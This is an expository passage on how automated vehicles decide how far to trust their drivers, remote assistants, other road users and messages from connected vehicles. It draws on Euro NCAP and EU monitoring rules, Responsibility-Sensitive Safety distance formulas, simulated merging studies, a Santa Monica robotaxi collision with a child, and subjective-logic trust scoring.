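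The vehicle also has to turn a probability into a decision, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an open problem. The right threshold depends partly on what else the car could do. If, to use invented numbers, a failed takeover causes 100 units of harm and a stop on the hard shoulder causes 5, handing over is better only when 100 × (1 − trust) is less than 5, so trust must exceed 0.95. If the only alternative is to stop in a live lane, which causes 60 units of harm, trust need only exceed 0.4. One fixed threshold would therefore be wrong in many situations. The harm values are also value judgements, and a manufacturer that gave more weight to passengers' comfort would set them differently from one that cared only about injuries.

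### What a camera can infer

Most systems monitor the driver's current state with a camera that tracks her head, eyes and eyelids. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) separates states that a driver can end immediately, such as looking at a phone, from those she can't, such as drowsiness. It counts closed eyes as a microsleep after one to two seconds and as sleep after three. It classes a driver as unresponsive if her eyes stay closed for six seconds, or if she doesn't look at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning.

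Drivers look away mainly by turning their head, which Euro NCAP calls an "owl" movement, or by moving only their eyes, which it calls a "lizard" movement. Software that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward and reads a message in her lap. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has test drivers make both movements while wearing a randomly chosen accessory that may obscure the face. The laboratories check only a sample of cases, and Euro NCAP relies on evidence from the manufacturer for the rest.

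The protocol also awards points for detecting phones in positions that a camera can easily misjudge, such as high on the steering wheel or in front of the windscreen to one side, but it excludes the central part of the windscreen. A system could therefore pass every phone test and still miss a driver holding a phone directly in line with the road.

### Long glances and accumulated glances

According to the Norwegian legal database Europalov, the European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since 7 July 2026. The technical limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but they affect a car's safety rating.

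| | EU rule | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long glance | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more | 3 to 4 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
| Where the driver is looking | Low areas, such as her lap or the footwell | Also mirrors, side windows and passengers |
| Repeated short glances | No required limit | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Response | Warning | Warning, earlier intervention or both |

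The two standards would treat some drivers very differently. A driver on a motorway might repeatedly read her phone for three seconds and then look up for half a second. She would be looking away 86% of the time, but no single look at the phone would reach the EU limit. Euro NCAP adds up the time she looks away, and after 11.5 seconds that total would reach ten seconds, provided that half a second is too short to reset the count. Manufacturers declare their own reset time, and Euro NCAP's test drivers look at the road for less than that time.

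Under the EU rule, a brief glance out of the low area and back must not reset the timer. But the manufacturer decides what counts as brief, and may set the limit as low as 50 milliseconds. Manufacturers may also add warnings for accumulated glances.

In a letter to the Commission, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) complained that the draft rule was too lenient and criticized it for counting only gazes into a limited area. The final rule still has that limit. It has also become a model for other countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that a United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on it in March 2026, with all 35 parties present in favour.

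Regulators had no agreed limit for accumulated glances away from the road. A research review for the European Commission found one threshold for repeated glances, more than two seconds in any six, and two contradictory thresholds for total glance time. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the two-in-six threshold at least 2.6 seconds before impact. A driver who checked her mirrors and speedometer for just over two seconds in heavy traffic would also exceed it, and frequent warnings of that kind might lead people to switch the system off. The EU rule lets them do so, although the warning comes back on at the next start.

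The EU's spot checks are also easier to meet than Euro NCAP's requirements. They need only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or beard. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work for drivers with clear glasses, face masks and long beards, and for people aged 16 to 80 of any skin colour.

### What the car does with its estimate

A car that relies less on a distracted driver should intervene sooner. Euro NCAP awards points if the collision warning or automatic brake acts at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. At 80 km/h, the car travels 4.4 metres in that time. The earlier timing must take effect within one second of the driver looking away, well before the software would classify the driver as distracted. If the car wrongly treats an attentive driver as distracted, the driver gets an unnecessarily early warning.

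Lane support differs in that the protocol also makes it less sensitive for attentive drivers and lets manufacturers suppress it completely. This spares drivers warnings when they cross a line deliberately. But monitors can be wrong about attention, as Ford's was in both BlueCruise crashes, and a driver wrongly classed as attentive would lose a protection she needed.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) adds criteria for Level 2. If something blocks the monitoring camera, the assistance must switch off within ten seconds. Cars earn extra points for locking the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the trip after three distractions within 30 minutes. This lockout is a simple form of artificial trust based on the driver's record, because the car stops relying on someone who has repeatedly failed to supervise it. If the driver is unresponsive,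 the car should make a controlled stop, or at least slow to a crawl. It earns more points if it can first move to a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

The same protocol lets the car wait longer before warning a driver who is using the assistance, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3. The delay must vary with the situation, such as whether pedestrians are present, and the normal limit must still apply in at least one demanding situation. Fewer warnings may make drivers more willing to leave the monitoring on. But at 110 km/h the car travels 46 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. The Boston drivers also became more distracted with assistance than without it, which is a reason to warn them earlier.

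### Is the driver ready to take over?

At Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away, the car needs to estimate how quickly the driver could take over again. At a minimum, the driver must be awake and in the driver's seat. Under UN Regulation 157, as adopted in 2020 for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, a driver counts as available only if the system has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls.

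Someone can be available in this sense but still far from ready. She may have a laptop on her knees, or not know that a lorry is overtaking. To estimate readiness, the car has to compare the time she needs with the time she has. As an invented example, suppose that drivers who are watching a film need seven seconds on average to put it away, look around and regain control, with a standard deviation of two seconds. If these times are normally distributed, about 93% of drivers will be ready within ten seconds but only 69% within eight. Making the request two seconds later therefore more than quadruples the chance that a driver in the same state won't be ready in time, so the car should combine its estimate of the driver with a forecast of the road.

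The capability model could supply the other half of the estimate, which is whether a driver who has looked up can handle what she finds. The vehicle could use the camera to lower her upper bound for noticing hazards while she is watching a film, and raise it again once she has been looking at the road for several seconds. The Michigan team did not try this, and experiments with real takeovers would be needed to set the sizes of the adjustments.

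The driver's trust in the car is relevant too. In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) argue that when a person trusts a robot so much that she becomes careless, the robot should rely on her less. This would reverse the usual pattern between people, where trust tends to encourage trust in return. Their example was a robot that removes screws from car batteries, and they had not yet tested the idea. They suggest that the robot look for signs that are already part of the task, such as attention and compliance with safety rules, so that the person has no extra work. Before giving up control, a car could look at whether the driver checks the mirrors and steers steadily. Steady steering is much better evidence of readiness than a spoken "I'm ready" or a hand on the wheel.

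### Checking a remote assistant's answer

A remote assistant is usually awake and looking at the right screen, so the car has to decide how much one answer should change its own assessment. Alhaji and colleagues note that a robot that trusts a person unconditionally will act on that person's mistakes, while one with no trust has to verify every action, which slows the work down. None of the nine vehicle papers in the review by Vinanzi and colleagues appears to deal with remote assistants, so what follows is a design argument without experimental support.

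The car can treat the answer as evidence and combine it with the evidence from its sensors. Take a case like the one in Austin, and suppose that the software is 95% sure the school bus has its stop signals on, while assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. If the assistant says "no", the chance that the signals are on becomes:

(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.28

So if an assistant who is right 98% of the time says no children are boarding, there is still a 28% chance that they are. If wrongly passing the bus is 10,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should go only when that chance is below about 1 in 10,000. A second assistant who also said "no" would reduce the chance to 0.8%, which is still too high. The second answer would lower the chance by less if both people were looking at the same blurred picture, because they would tend to make the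 same mistake.

The car should therefore wait until its own sensors detect that the lights are off and the stop arms have folded. It can follow an instruction to be more careful without this check. If the software had been about to pass the bus and the assistant had said "stop", obeying would have delayed the car by a few seconds at most.

One objection is that cars ask for help because their perception is unreliable. A car that always trusted its sensors over the answer would gain nothing from asking, and it could sit for an hour behind a broken-down bus because the bus's lights were stuck on. The calculation partly accounts for this, since a less certain car would give the answer more influence, but only if the 95% is well calibrated. The car also needs another source of help when the disagreement persists, such as a supervisor with access to more cameras or a person at the scene.

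How much the car should check also depends on what it can still correct after it starts to move. If an assistant says a parked van is safe to pass, the car can pull out slowly and stop if it detects oncoming traffic. Driving past a school bus gives the car less chance to correct a mistake, because a child may run out from behind the bus.

The car could also show the assistant what it has detected, for example by outlining the extended stop arm in the picture, and ask for an explanation if the answer contradicts what it detected. It should check the scene again just before acting, because a correct answer may be out of date a few seconds later. Operators could record each assistant's accuracy by type of question and picture quality. This record would suit the capability model quite well, since a dark or blurred image raises the skill the question requires.

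### A following truck that rates its leader

A driver who is already at the wheel gives the software continuous evidence of how well she drives. In the truck platoons that Li and colleagues studied, each automated follower uses such evidence to set its distance from the human-driven truck in front:

gap = minimum gap × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − trust))

At full trust, the vehicle keeps the minimum gap, which is the distance covered in one second, or 27.8 metres at 100 km/h. At zero trust, the gap grows to 41.7 metres. At each step, the software keeps 80% of the old trust score and adds 20% of the latest rating of the leader's driving. A single rating of 0.3 lowers a score of 1 to 0.86 and widens the gap to 29.7 metres. If the poor driving continues, the score approaches 0.3 and the gap approaches 37.5 metres.

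In the team's simulation, the leader drove badly for half a second, and the gap grew from about 28 metres to 37 or 38. Both returned to normal soon afterwards. No real truck could open the gap that quickly, because the follower would have to travel about 70 km/h slower than the leader during that half second. The simulation treats the follower's target distance as its actual distance, so it shows how the score behaves but not how safe the convoy would be.

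The hardest part is telling skill from carelessness. A leader who slows down and leaves more room in the rain is driving less consistently than before, but better. Li and colleagues suggest training software on expert drivers' behaviour so that it recognizes such adjustments. They also assume that the leader drives better when she trusts the trucks behind her, but acknowledge that trust might make some drivers less vigilant.

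A single score also loses information that the capability model would keep. A leader who forgets to signal and a leader who brakes abruptly could get the same score, but a longer gap helps mainly with the braking. Even a driver with an excellent record can still brake hard for a deer, so the one-second minimum has to be safe for an emergency stop by any leader, however high her score.

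## How far should a vehicle count on other road users to behave as expected?

A vehicle can build up a record of its own driver or of a remote assistant, but it meets most other road users only once, for a few seconds. It has to infer their intentions from movement, context and traffic rules, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

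A vehicle that assumed the worst of everyone could not drive at all. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to argue that a car could avoid all such positions only by "staying in the parking lot". A merging car that assumed the worst would wait on the ramp until the motorway was empty. But a car that counts on others to give way will sooner or later pull out in front of someone who doesn't, as Google's test car did with a bus in 2016.

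Engineers can choose an assumption somewhere in between by setting limits on what any road user might reasonably do and preparing the car for everything within those limits. They can also have the car estimate how each road user is likely to behave.

### A safe distance from the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors work at Mobileye, a company that develops driving automation. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It starts from five rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

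For the first rule, the model imagines that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the limit allows. The car behind speeds up until it responds, then brakes only as hard as it can guarantee. The safe gap is the extra distance that the car behind needs to stop:

gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes *ρ* seconds to respond, accelerating at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

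Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s². If the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s², the sum looks like this:

| Part of the manoeuvre | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind, before it responds | 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² | 21 m |
| Car behind, braking from 22 m/s | 22² ÷ (2 × 4) | 60.5 m |
| Car ahead, braking from 20 m/s | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | 25 m |
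| Safe gap | 21 + 60.5 − 25 | 56.5 m |

The only term that expresses trust in the other driver is *B*, and changing it changes the gap:

| Hardest braking expected from the car ahead | Safe gap | Time to cover the gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 3.1 s |
| No limit (it could stop dead) | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |

If the car behind keeps a gap of 48.2 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the worst case, in which everything else also goes badly, is a collision at about 29 km/h. If the car behind holds its speed until it brakes, and also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with 28 metres to spare.

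Improving the car's own brakes shortens the gap more than assuming that the driver ahead will brake less hard. Lowering *B* from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 8 metres, but raising the car's own guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens it by 20. The car must be able to achieve that guaranteed braking on the current road surface, so a wet road removes much of the benefit.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule will never hit the car ahead. Before any collision, the gap must become too short. From that moment, the rule lets the car accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then requires it to brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe gap is defined so that no collision can happen in that period, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms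 this part of the model with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

A proof is appealing because road testing takes so long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours of driving, and think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again.

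The proof assumes that the car ahead will not brake harder than *B* or reverse. The model also assumes more cooperation in some encounters than in others. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, it defines the distance as safe if both can brake to a stop in time, but that distance is too short if the oncoming driver is asleep and doesn't brake.

Passengers may also object that the model is about blame. A car that obeys it should never cause a crash, but they could still be hurt in one that somebody else caused. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that maps where other road users could go in the next second or two, leaving out behaviour for which they alone would be responsible. Both methods need some exclusion of this kind, as the surrounded car shows. The model's fifth rule softens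 the exclusion by requiring a car to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault if it can do so safely.

### Who sets the limits?

A higher value of *B* makes crashes rarer but traffic slower, so no measurement can settle which value is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving a social one, meaning that it depends on what a particular society accepts. On that view, a car might need different limits in different countries.

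The engineering association IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which an overview by IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, the standard lists what developers must make an assumption about:

| Situation | Behaviour that needs a limit |
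|---|---|
| Following another road user | Hardest braking |
| Passing alongside one | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Driving with one behind | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| Meeting a pedestrian who is crossing | Speed, how quickly they turn, response time |

The overview gives the limits as symbols, without values. It found only two relevant figures in regulation at the time. One was Germany's assumption that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to the 61.5-metre gap above. The other was in a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, which treats a situation as an emergency if the car itself needs to brake harder than 5 m/s².

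Two developers could therefore both consider every assumption on the list and still build cars that drive very differently. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose values for the assumptions and update them as a situation unfolds. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the group has also completed an amendment that adds road users and situations, including new lane-change scenarios. The group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators attend only occasionally, as observers. The companies know the technical problems best, but they also benefit from limits that let their cars drive more briskly.

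The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, adds that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. In Tempe, Uber's software classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle and later as a bicycle. Careful limits for pedestrians would not have helped while the software was applying the limits for vehicles or bicycles.

### Estimating how cooperative a driver is

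Fixed limits are the same for patient and impatient drivers, which is a drawback at a motorway ramp. In the example, a merging car with a response time of 0.5 seconds and guaranteed braking of 8 m/s² can safely follow the car ahead at only 13 metres. But the human driver behind the merging car still needs the longer gap, and in dense traffic she will have to make room. The merging car would do better if it could tell whether she is likely to do so.

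In 2019 Schwarting and colleagues approached this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight people give to the interests of others. They expressed it as an angle:

value of an action = cos(angle) × own benefit + sin(angle) × other person's benefit

At 0° a driver cares only about herself, and at 45° she gives equal weight to herself and the other driver. The software looks for the angle that best explains how she has been driving. It then predicts her next move by treating the encounter as a game in which each driver picks the action with the highest value given what the other does.

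In an invented example, letting the car in delays her by 2 seconds and saves the car 5. She will yield if her angle is above about 22°. If a lorry close behind makes slowing down worse for her, say as bad as a 6-second delay, she will yield only above about 50°. A driver at 45° would therefore let the car in only if the lorry were not there. Software that failed to detect the lorry would mistake this considerate driver for a selfish one.

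### Two simulated tests at motorway ramps

Two studies from 2025 use estimates of this kind in a car's decisions. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, put 36 drivers in a simulator at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Half were aggressive drivers and half were defensive, according to a questionnaire. An automated car on a ramp signalled to merge, and each driver decided whether to let it in.

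The car's software predicted many possible paths for the driver and sorted them into pulling ahead, dropping back and unclear. It estimated the driver's trust in the car as the share of paths in the first two groups. If 90 of 100 predicted paths had her pulling ahead and the other ten were unclear, the score would be 0.9, the same as if 90 had her dropping back. The score therefore measures how clear her intention is, which is useful to a merging car. But it doesn't measure trust in the sense of counting on someone to yield, because a driver who is determined to close the gap can score as high as one who is opening it.

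With the trust estimate, the car drove faster (13 to 15 m/s instead of 11 to 13) and more smoothly than it did using the same planner without the estimate. The smallest time gap between the car and the human driver did not change significantly, and there were no collisions. The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because even 36 merges without one would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 8% per merge.

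Merges with drivers who reported low trust were less consistent. Among defensive drivers, the smallest time gap fell as low as 0.84 seconds in the low-trust group, while the median in the high-trust group was 2.44 seconds. Pan and colleagues conclude that drivers' trust makes merging smoother and safer. But the drivers filled in the trust questionnaire after the merge, so a close call may have lowered their trust instead.

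The other study, by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, had no human participants. It simulated a ramp joining a 10-kilometre motorway, where connected automated cars learned by trial and error and simple rules controlled the "human" drivers. Each automated car kept a trust score for its neighbours:

new trust = 0.4 × old trust + 0.6 × latest act

The latest act counts as 1 if it helped the car towards its goal and 0 if it didn't. At a score of 0.4 or more, the car cooperates, for instance by opening a gap. Below that, it drives defensively. Here is how the score of one neighbour might change:

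| Neighbour's latest act | New trust | Car's response |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | Cooperates |
| Helps | 0.80 | Cooperates |
| Helps again | 0.92 | Cooperates |
| Gets in the way | 0.37 | Drives defensively |
| Helps | 0.75 | Cooperates |

With these settings the last act alone decides whether the car cooperates, and the earlier ones affect only how strongly. A habitually aggressive driver can regain the car's cooperation with one helpful move. The truck platoons used a slower update that kept 80% of the old score. That update would have raised this neighbour's score from 0.50 to 0.68 after the two helpful acts and lowered it to 0.54 after the bad move, so the car would have kept cooperating. The score also ignores motives, so a driver who blocks the merging car because she is braking for an animal loses as much trust as one who does it out of spite.

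In the heaviest traffic, with only automated cars on the road, 2.5% of merges ended in a collision when the cars used the trust-based method, compared with 5.2% when they followed fixed rules. Average travel time fell from 780 to 700 seconds. Because no human drivers were involved, these results show that automated cars can coordinate with each other, but not that they can predict what unfamiliar road users will do. The results from mixed traffic are more relevant. When the share of automated cars suddenly fell from 70% to 30%, traffic recovered in 410 seconds with the trust-based method, 610 with the next best method and more than 1,000 with fixed rules.

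The absolute rates also look unrealistic. With only simulated human drivers, 10.5% of merges in heavy traffic led to a conflict, and a real ramp with that rate would soon be closed. Rahmani and colleagues explain that rule-based driver models reproduce overall traffic patterns but do not represent well how much individuals vary, which is what a trust score is meant to detect. Pan and colleagues leave more varied human behaviour, and drivers who deliberately exploit the score, to future work.

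Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt simulation for a more basic reason. A simulator that accurately predicts crashes for one driving style may fail for another, because people might react to the new style in ways that nobody programmed. Adapting to each driver is a new driving style, so these methods need trials in real traffic before anyone can say how well they work.

### What can a few seconds of observation show?

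A car usually watches a stranger for only a few seconds, which is very little to judge a character by. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians waiting at a certain kerb step out in front of a car. Of those who step out, 60% have not looked towards it in the last two seconds, and of those who wait, 30% have not. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the one a car would make:

- If the pedestrian hasn't looked, the chance that she steps out is (0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 10%.
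- If she has looked, it is (0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.7), or about 3%.

The glance lowers the risk considerably, but a 3% chance that she won't wait is still far too high for the car to drive past as though she certainly will. Watching her for longer may not help much, since a person absorbed in a phone call keeps giving the same evidence.

Such estimates can be defended because the car only needs to predict what a person will do in the next second or two, not what sort of person she is. A pedestrian stepping towards the kerb or a driver easing off is fairly direct evidence of that. The car can also test its prediction. When merging, for example, it can signal, move towards the edge of its lane and check whether the driver beside it drops back, although this works only if the driver understands that the car is trying to merge.

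Fixed limits should determine what the car may do, and the car should use its estimate of other drivers' behavior only to choose among the options that remain. At a ramp, the car could use the estimate to pick the driver most likely to make room, but it would complete the merge only once the gap was long enough. If that driver sped up instead, the car would lose a few seconds, whereas the same mistake would cause a collision if the estimate could allow the car to enter a gap shorter than the limit. The drawback is that the car will sometimes pass up a gap that a bold human driver would have taken.

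### Children, hidden pedestrians and large vehicles

How far a vehicle can reasonably count on other road users depends on where it is and who they are. After the collision with the bus, Google changed its software to treat large vehicles as less likely to yield. A car should also treat children as less predictable, and near a school it has to allow for children it can't yet detect.

The assumed speed of a hidden pedestrian matters enormously. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian who emerges between them has to cover 2 metres to reach its path. The car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². If it is very close when she appears, its front will already have passed by the time she reaches its path. If it is farther away, it has to be able to stop. Both conditions hold if:

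speed ≤ 2 × braking × (her time to reach the path − response time)

The pedestrian speeds in this table come from studies that IEEE's overview lists:

| Assumed pedestrian speed | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (average on a crosswalk) | 1.33 s | 48 km/h |
| 2.5 m/s (average peak when jogging) | 0.80 s | 17 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s (fastest jaywalker in one study) | 0.43 s | None is low enough |

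The formula is rough and leaves out the chance that she runs into the side of the car, but it shows why no car can allow for the fastest pedestrian behind every parked vehicle. Besides slowing down, a car can move over. If that gives a jogging pedestrian 3 metres to cover instead of 2, the highest speed rises from 17 to 40 km/h.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a collision with a hidden child in Santa Monica, California. At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi turned into a side street just after dropping off a passenger outside an elementary school. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front.

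The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services.

The speed limit at that point was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph (24 km/h) stretch had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before. Software that relied on the posted limit would have predicted fewer surprises just past that stretch, even though nothing about the children had changed. Accounting for the school, the time of day and the queue would have prevented this error. The NTSB has not said which of these factors the taxi's software considered.

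The girl came from the taxi's left and the impact was near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. She might have got clear if the taxi had arrived slightly later. A car takes 1.3 seconds to cover 10 metres at 17 mph, for example, and 1.5 seconds at 15 mph. A child running at 2.5 m/s covers almost half a metre in the extra time. These figures do not show that a slower taxi would have missed her, since the NTSB has not published the distance at which she became visible or the taxi's speed at impact.

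NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a separate investigation five days after the collision, asks whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, citing video, later described a queue. The difference affects what a car could have foreseen. A double-parked car outside a school is an obvious sign that children may be getting out, but a queue at a stop sign looks like ordinary traffic unless the software has learned that parents use it to drop off children. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026, and the agency has not published a probable cause.

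### Judging people by how they look

Expecting a child to run means classifying people by appearance, and few would object when it makes the car slow down. But if software used the same kind of classification and learned from traffic records that people of a certain age, or drivers of a certain make of car, tend to give way, it might cut in front of them more often. Such predictions could be accurate on average and still be unfair to individuals, who would get less room because of how others like them behave.

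Observed behaviour is a fairer basis than appearance, but it can still be unfair. A blind pedestrian may face an approaching car without knowing how close it is, and software that treats a turned head as proof of attention would predict that she will wait. Using estimates of cooperativeness also puts considerate drivers at a disadvantage. If a car pushes in wherever it predicts that people will yield, considerate drivers will wait more often than aggressive ones, and they may learn to be less considerate.

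Much of this unfairness comes from letting a favourable judgement reduce someone's protection. Designers could let a person's appearance make the car more careful than its normal limits, but never less careful. A short adult whom the car mistakes for a child would then get a little extra room, and a tall child whom it mistakes for an adult would still get the protection due to any pedestrian. This rule doesn't settle who should wait at a merge, where giving one driver more room means delaying another. It also works only if the car detects everyone equally well, which developers would have to check separately for people of different sizes, skin colours and ways of moving.

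## When should a vehicle believe what other machines tell it?

A vehicle can also receive traffic data directly from other vehicles and from roadside units, which are fixed radio stations that often have their own sensors. The most useful data concern places the vehicle's sensors can't reach, and these data are also the hardest to check.

### What connected vehicles send each other

European standards define several types of message, including:

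- Cooperative Awareness Messages, which give the sender's own position, speed and heading;
- Decentralized Environmental Notification Messages, which warn of an event such as emergency braking;
- Collective Perception Messages, which list objects that the sender's sensors have detected.

The last type supports cooperative perception, in which vehicles and roadside units share what they detect. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van. A car travelling at 50 km/h that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop. If a vehicle on the other side of the van reports her two seconds before she appears, the car has an extra 28 metres to react.

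In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) measured the gain at a roundabout, using a simulator and tests with a real vehicle in the loop. Their software divides the area into a grid and gives each cell a probability of being occupied, starting at 0.5. Each connected vehicle's observations raise or lower the probabilities of the cells in its view. One vehicle alone covered about 23% of the area. With six connected vehicles, coverage grew by 260%, and the share of occupied cells that the software recognized rose from 0.82 to 0.94. The team assumed good positioning and did not model the behaviour of the radio network.

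Cells that no vehicle can observe stay at 0.5, so the software doesn't treat a missing report as evidence that the road is clear. A car that did could drive into a pedestrian whom no vehicle could detect.

### Why a genuine message can be false

Connected vehicles digitally sign their messages, and a certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a registered device. The receiver can check that the message came from a registered device and that nobody altered it on the way. But a validly signed message can still contain wrong information, as the industry group 5GAA points out in *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025).

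Another machine's report can be wrong because of a sensor fault, such as a misaligned camera. A sender that misjudges its own position by 2 metres will misplace everything it reports, so it could report a pedestrian in the road when she is standing on the kerb. A sender may also misclassify objects that are distant or half-hidden.

Delay can make a correct report wrong. If a message is half a second old, a car that was travelling at 50 km/h is now about 7 metres from the reported position. The receiver can allow for this if the message has an accurate timestamp and the car has kept a steady course.

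Deceit is harder to deal with than a fault, because someone who controls a sender can choose which reports to falsify. A faulty camera tends to produce errors in many reports, whereas a deceptive sender might be accurate about everything except one vehicle at a junction.

### Checks that a single vehicle can make

The checks that take the least computation look for impossible values. *Establishing Safety and Trust in the V2X Ecosystem*, by the consultancy msg, gives as examples a speed above 400 km/h and a 90-degree change of direction within milliseconds. A receiver can also compare a reported position with its map.

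Other checks compare parts of the same sender's data. Antonopoulos and colleagues test whether each reported object lies within the sender's field of view, since a vehicle can't have detected something behind a wall. For emergency braking, 5GAA assumes that the receiver won't stop the car because of a warning alone, and will check whether the sender's awareness messages show a matching drop in speed.

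The receiver's own sensors provide stronger evidence where they have a clear view. If a laser scanner gets reflections from behind the reported position and none from the position itself, there is probably nothing there. If a van blocks the scanner's view, the lack of reflections from behind the van doesn't show whether a pedestrian is there.

Direct comparison therefore can't confirm the reports that add the most new information. But the vehicle can check the sender's reports about visible objects and use that record to judge the sender's reports about hidden ones.

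### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A record of nine checked reports should count for less than one of ninety, even if the share of correct reports is about the same. Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, set out as a way of reasoning with uncertain propositions, handles this by dividing an opinion into three parts that add up to 1. With *r* confirmed and *s* refuted reports, they are:

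- belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for the lack of prior knowledge, and 5GAA notes that how best to set it is an open question. Eight confirmed reports and one refuted report give a belief of 8/11, a disbelief of 1/11 and an uncertainty of 2/11:

| Sender's record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
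|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 confirmed, 1 refuted | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 80 confirmed, 10 refuted | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 50 confirmed, 50 refuted | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief turns an opinion back into a single probability. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, gives the formula as belief + base rate × uncertainty, where the base rate is the probability assumed without any evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, the first and last rows of the table both come to 0.5, so the single number does not distinguish a stranger from a sender that is wrong half the time.

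Now suppose that the sender with eight confirmed reports and one refuted report detects a pedestrian behind the van, with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. The receiver discounts this by its belief in the sender:

- belief in the pedestrian = 8/11 × 0.9 = 0.65
- uncertainty = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

When a vehicle distrusts the sender of a report about a pedestrian, it treats the report as uncertain rather than false, because an unreliable sender might be right this time.

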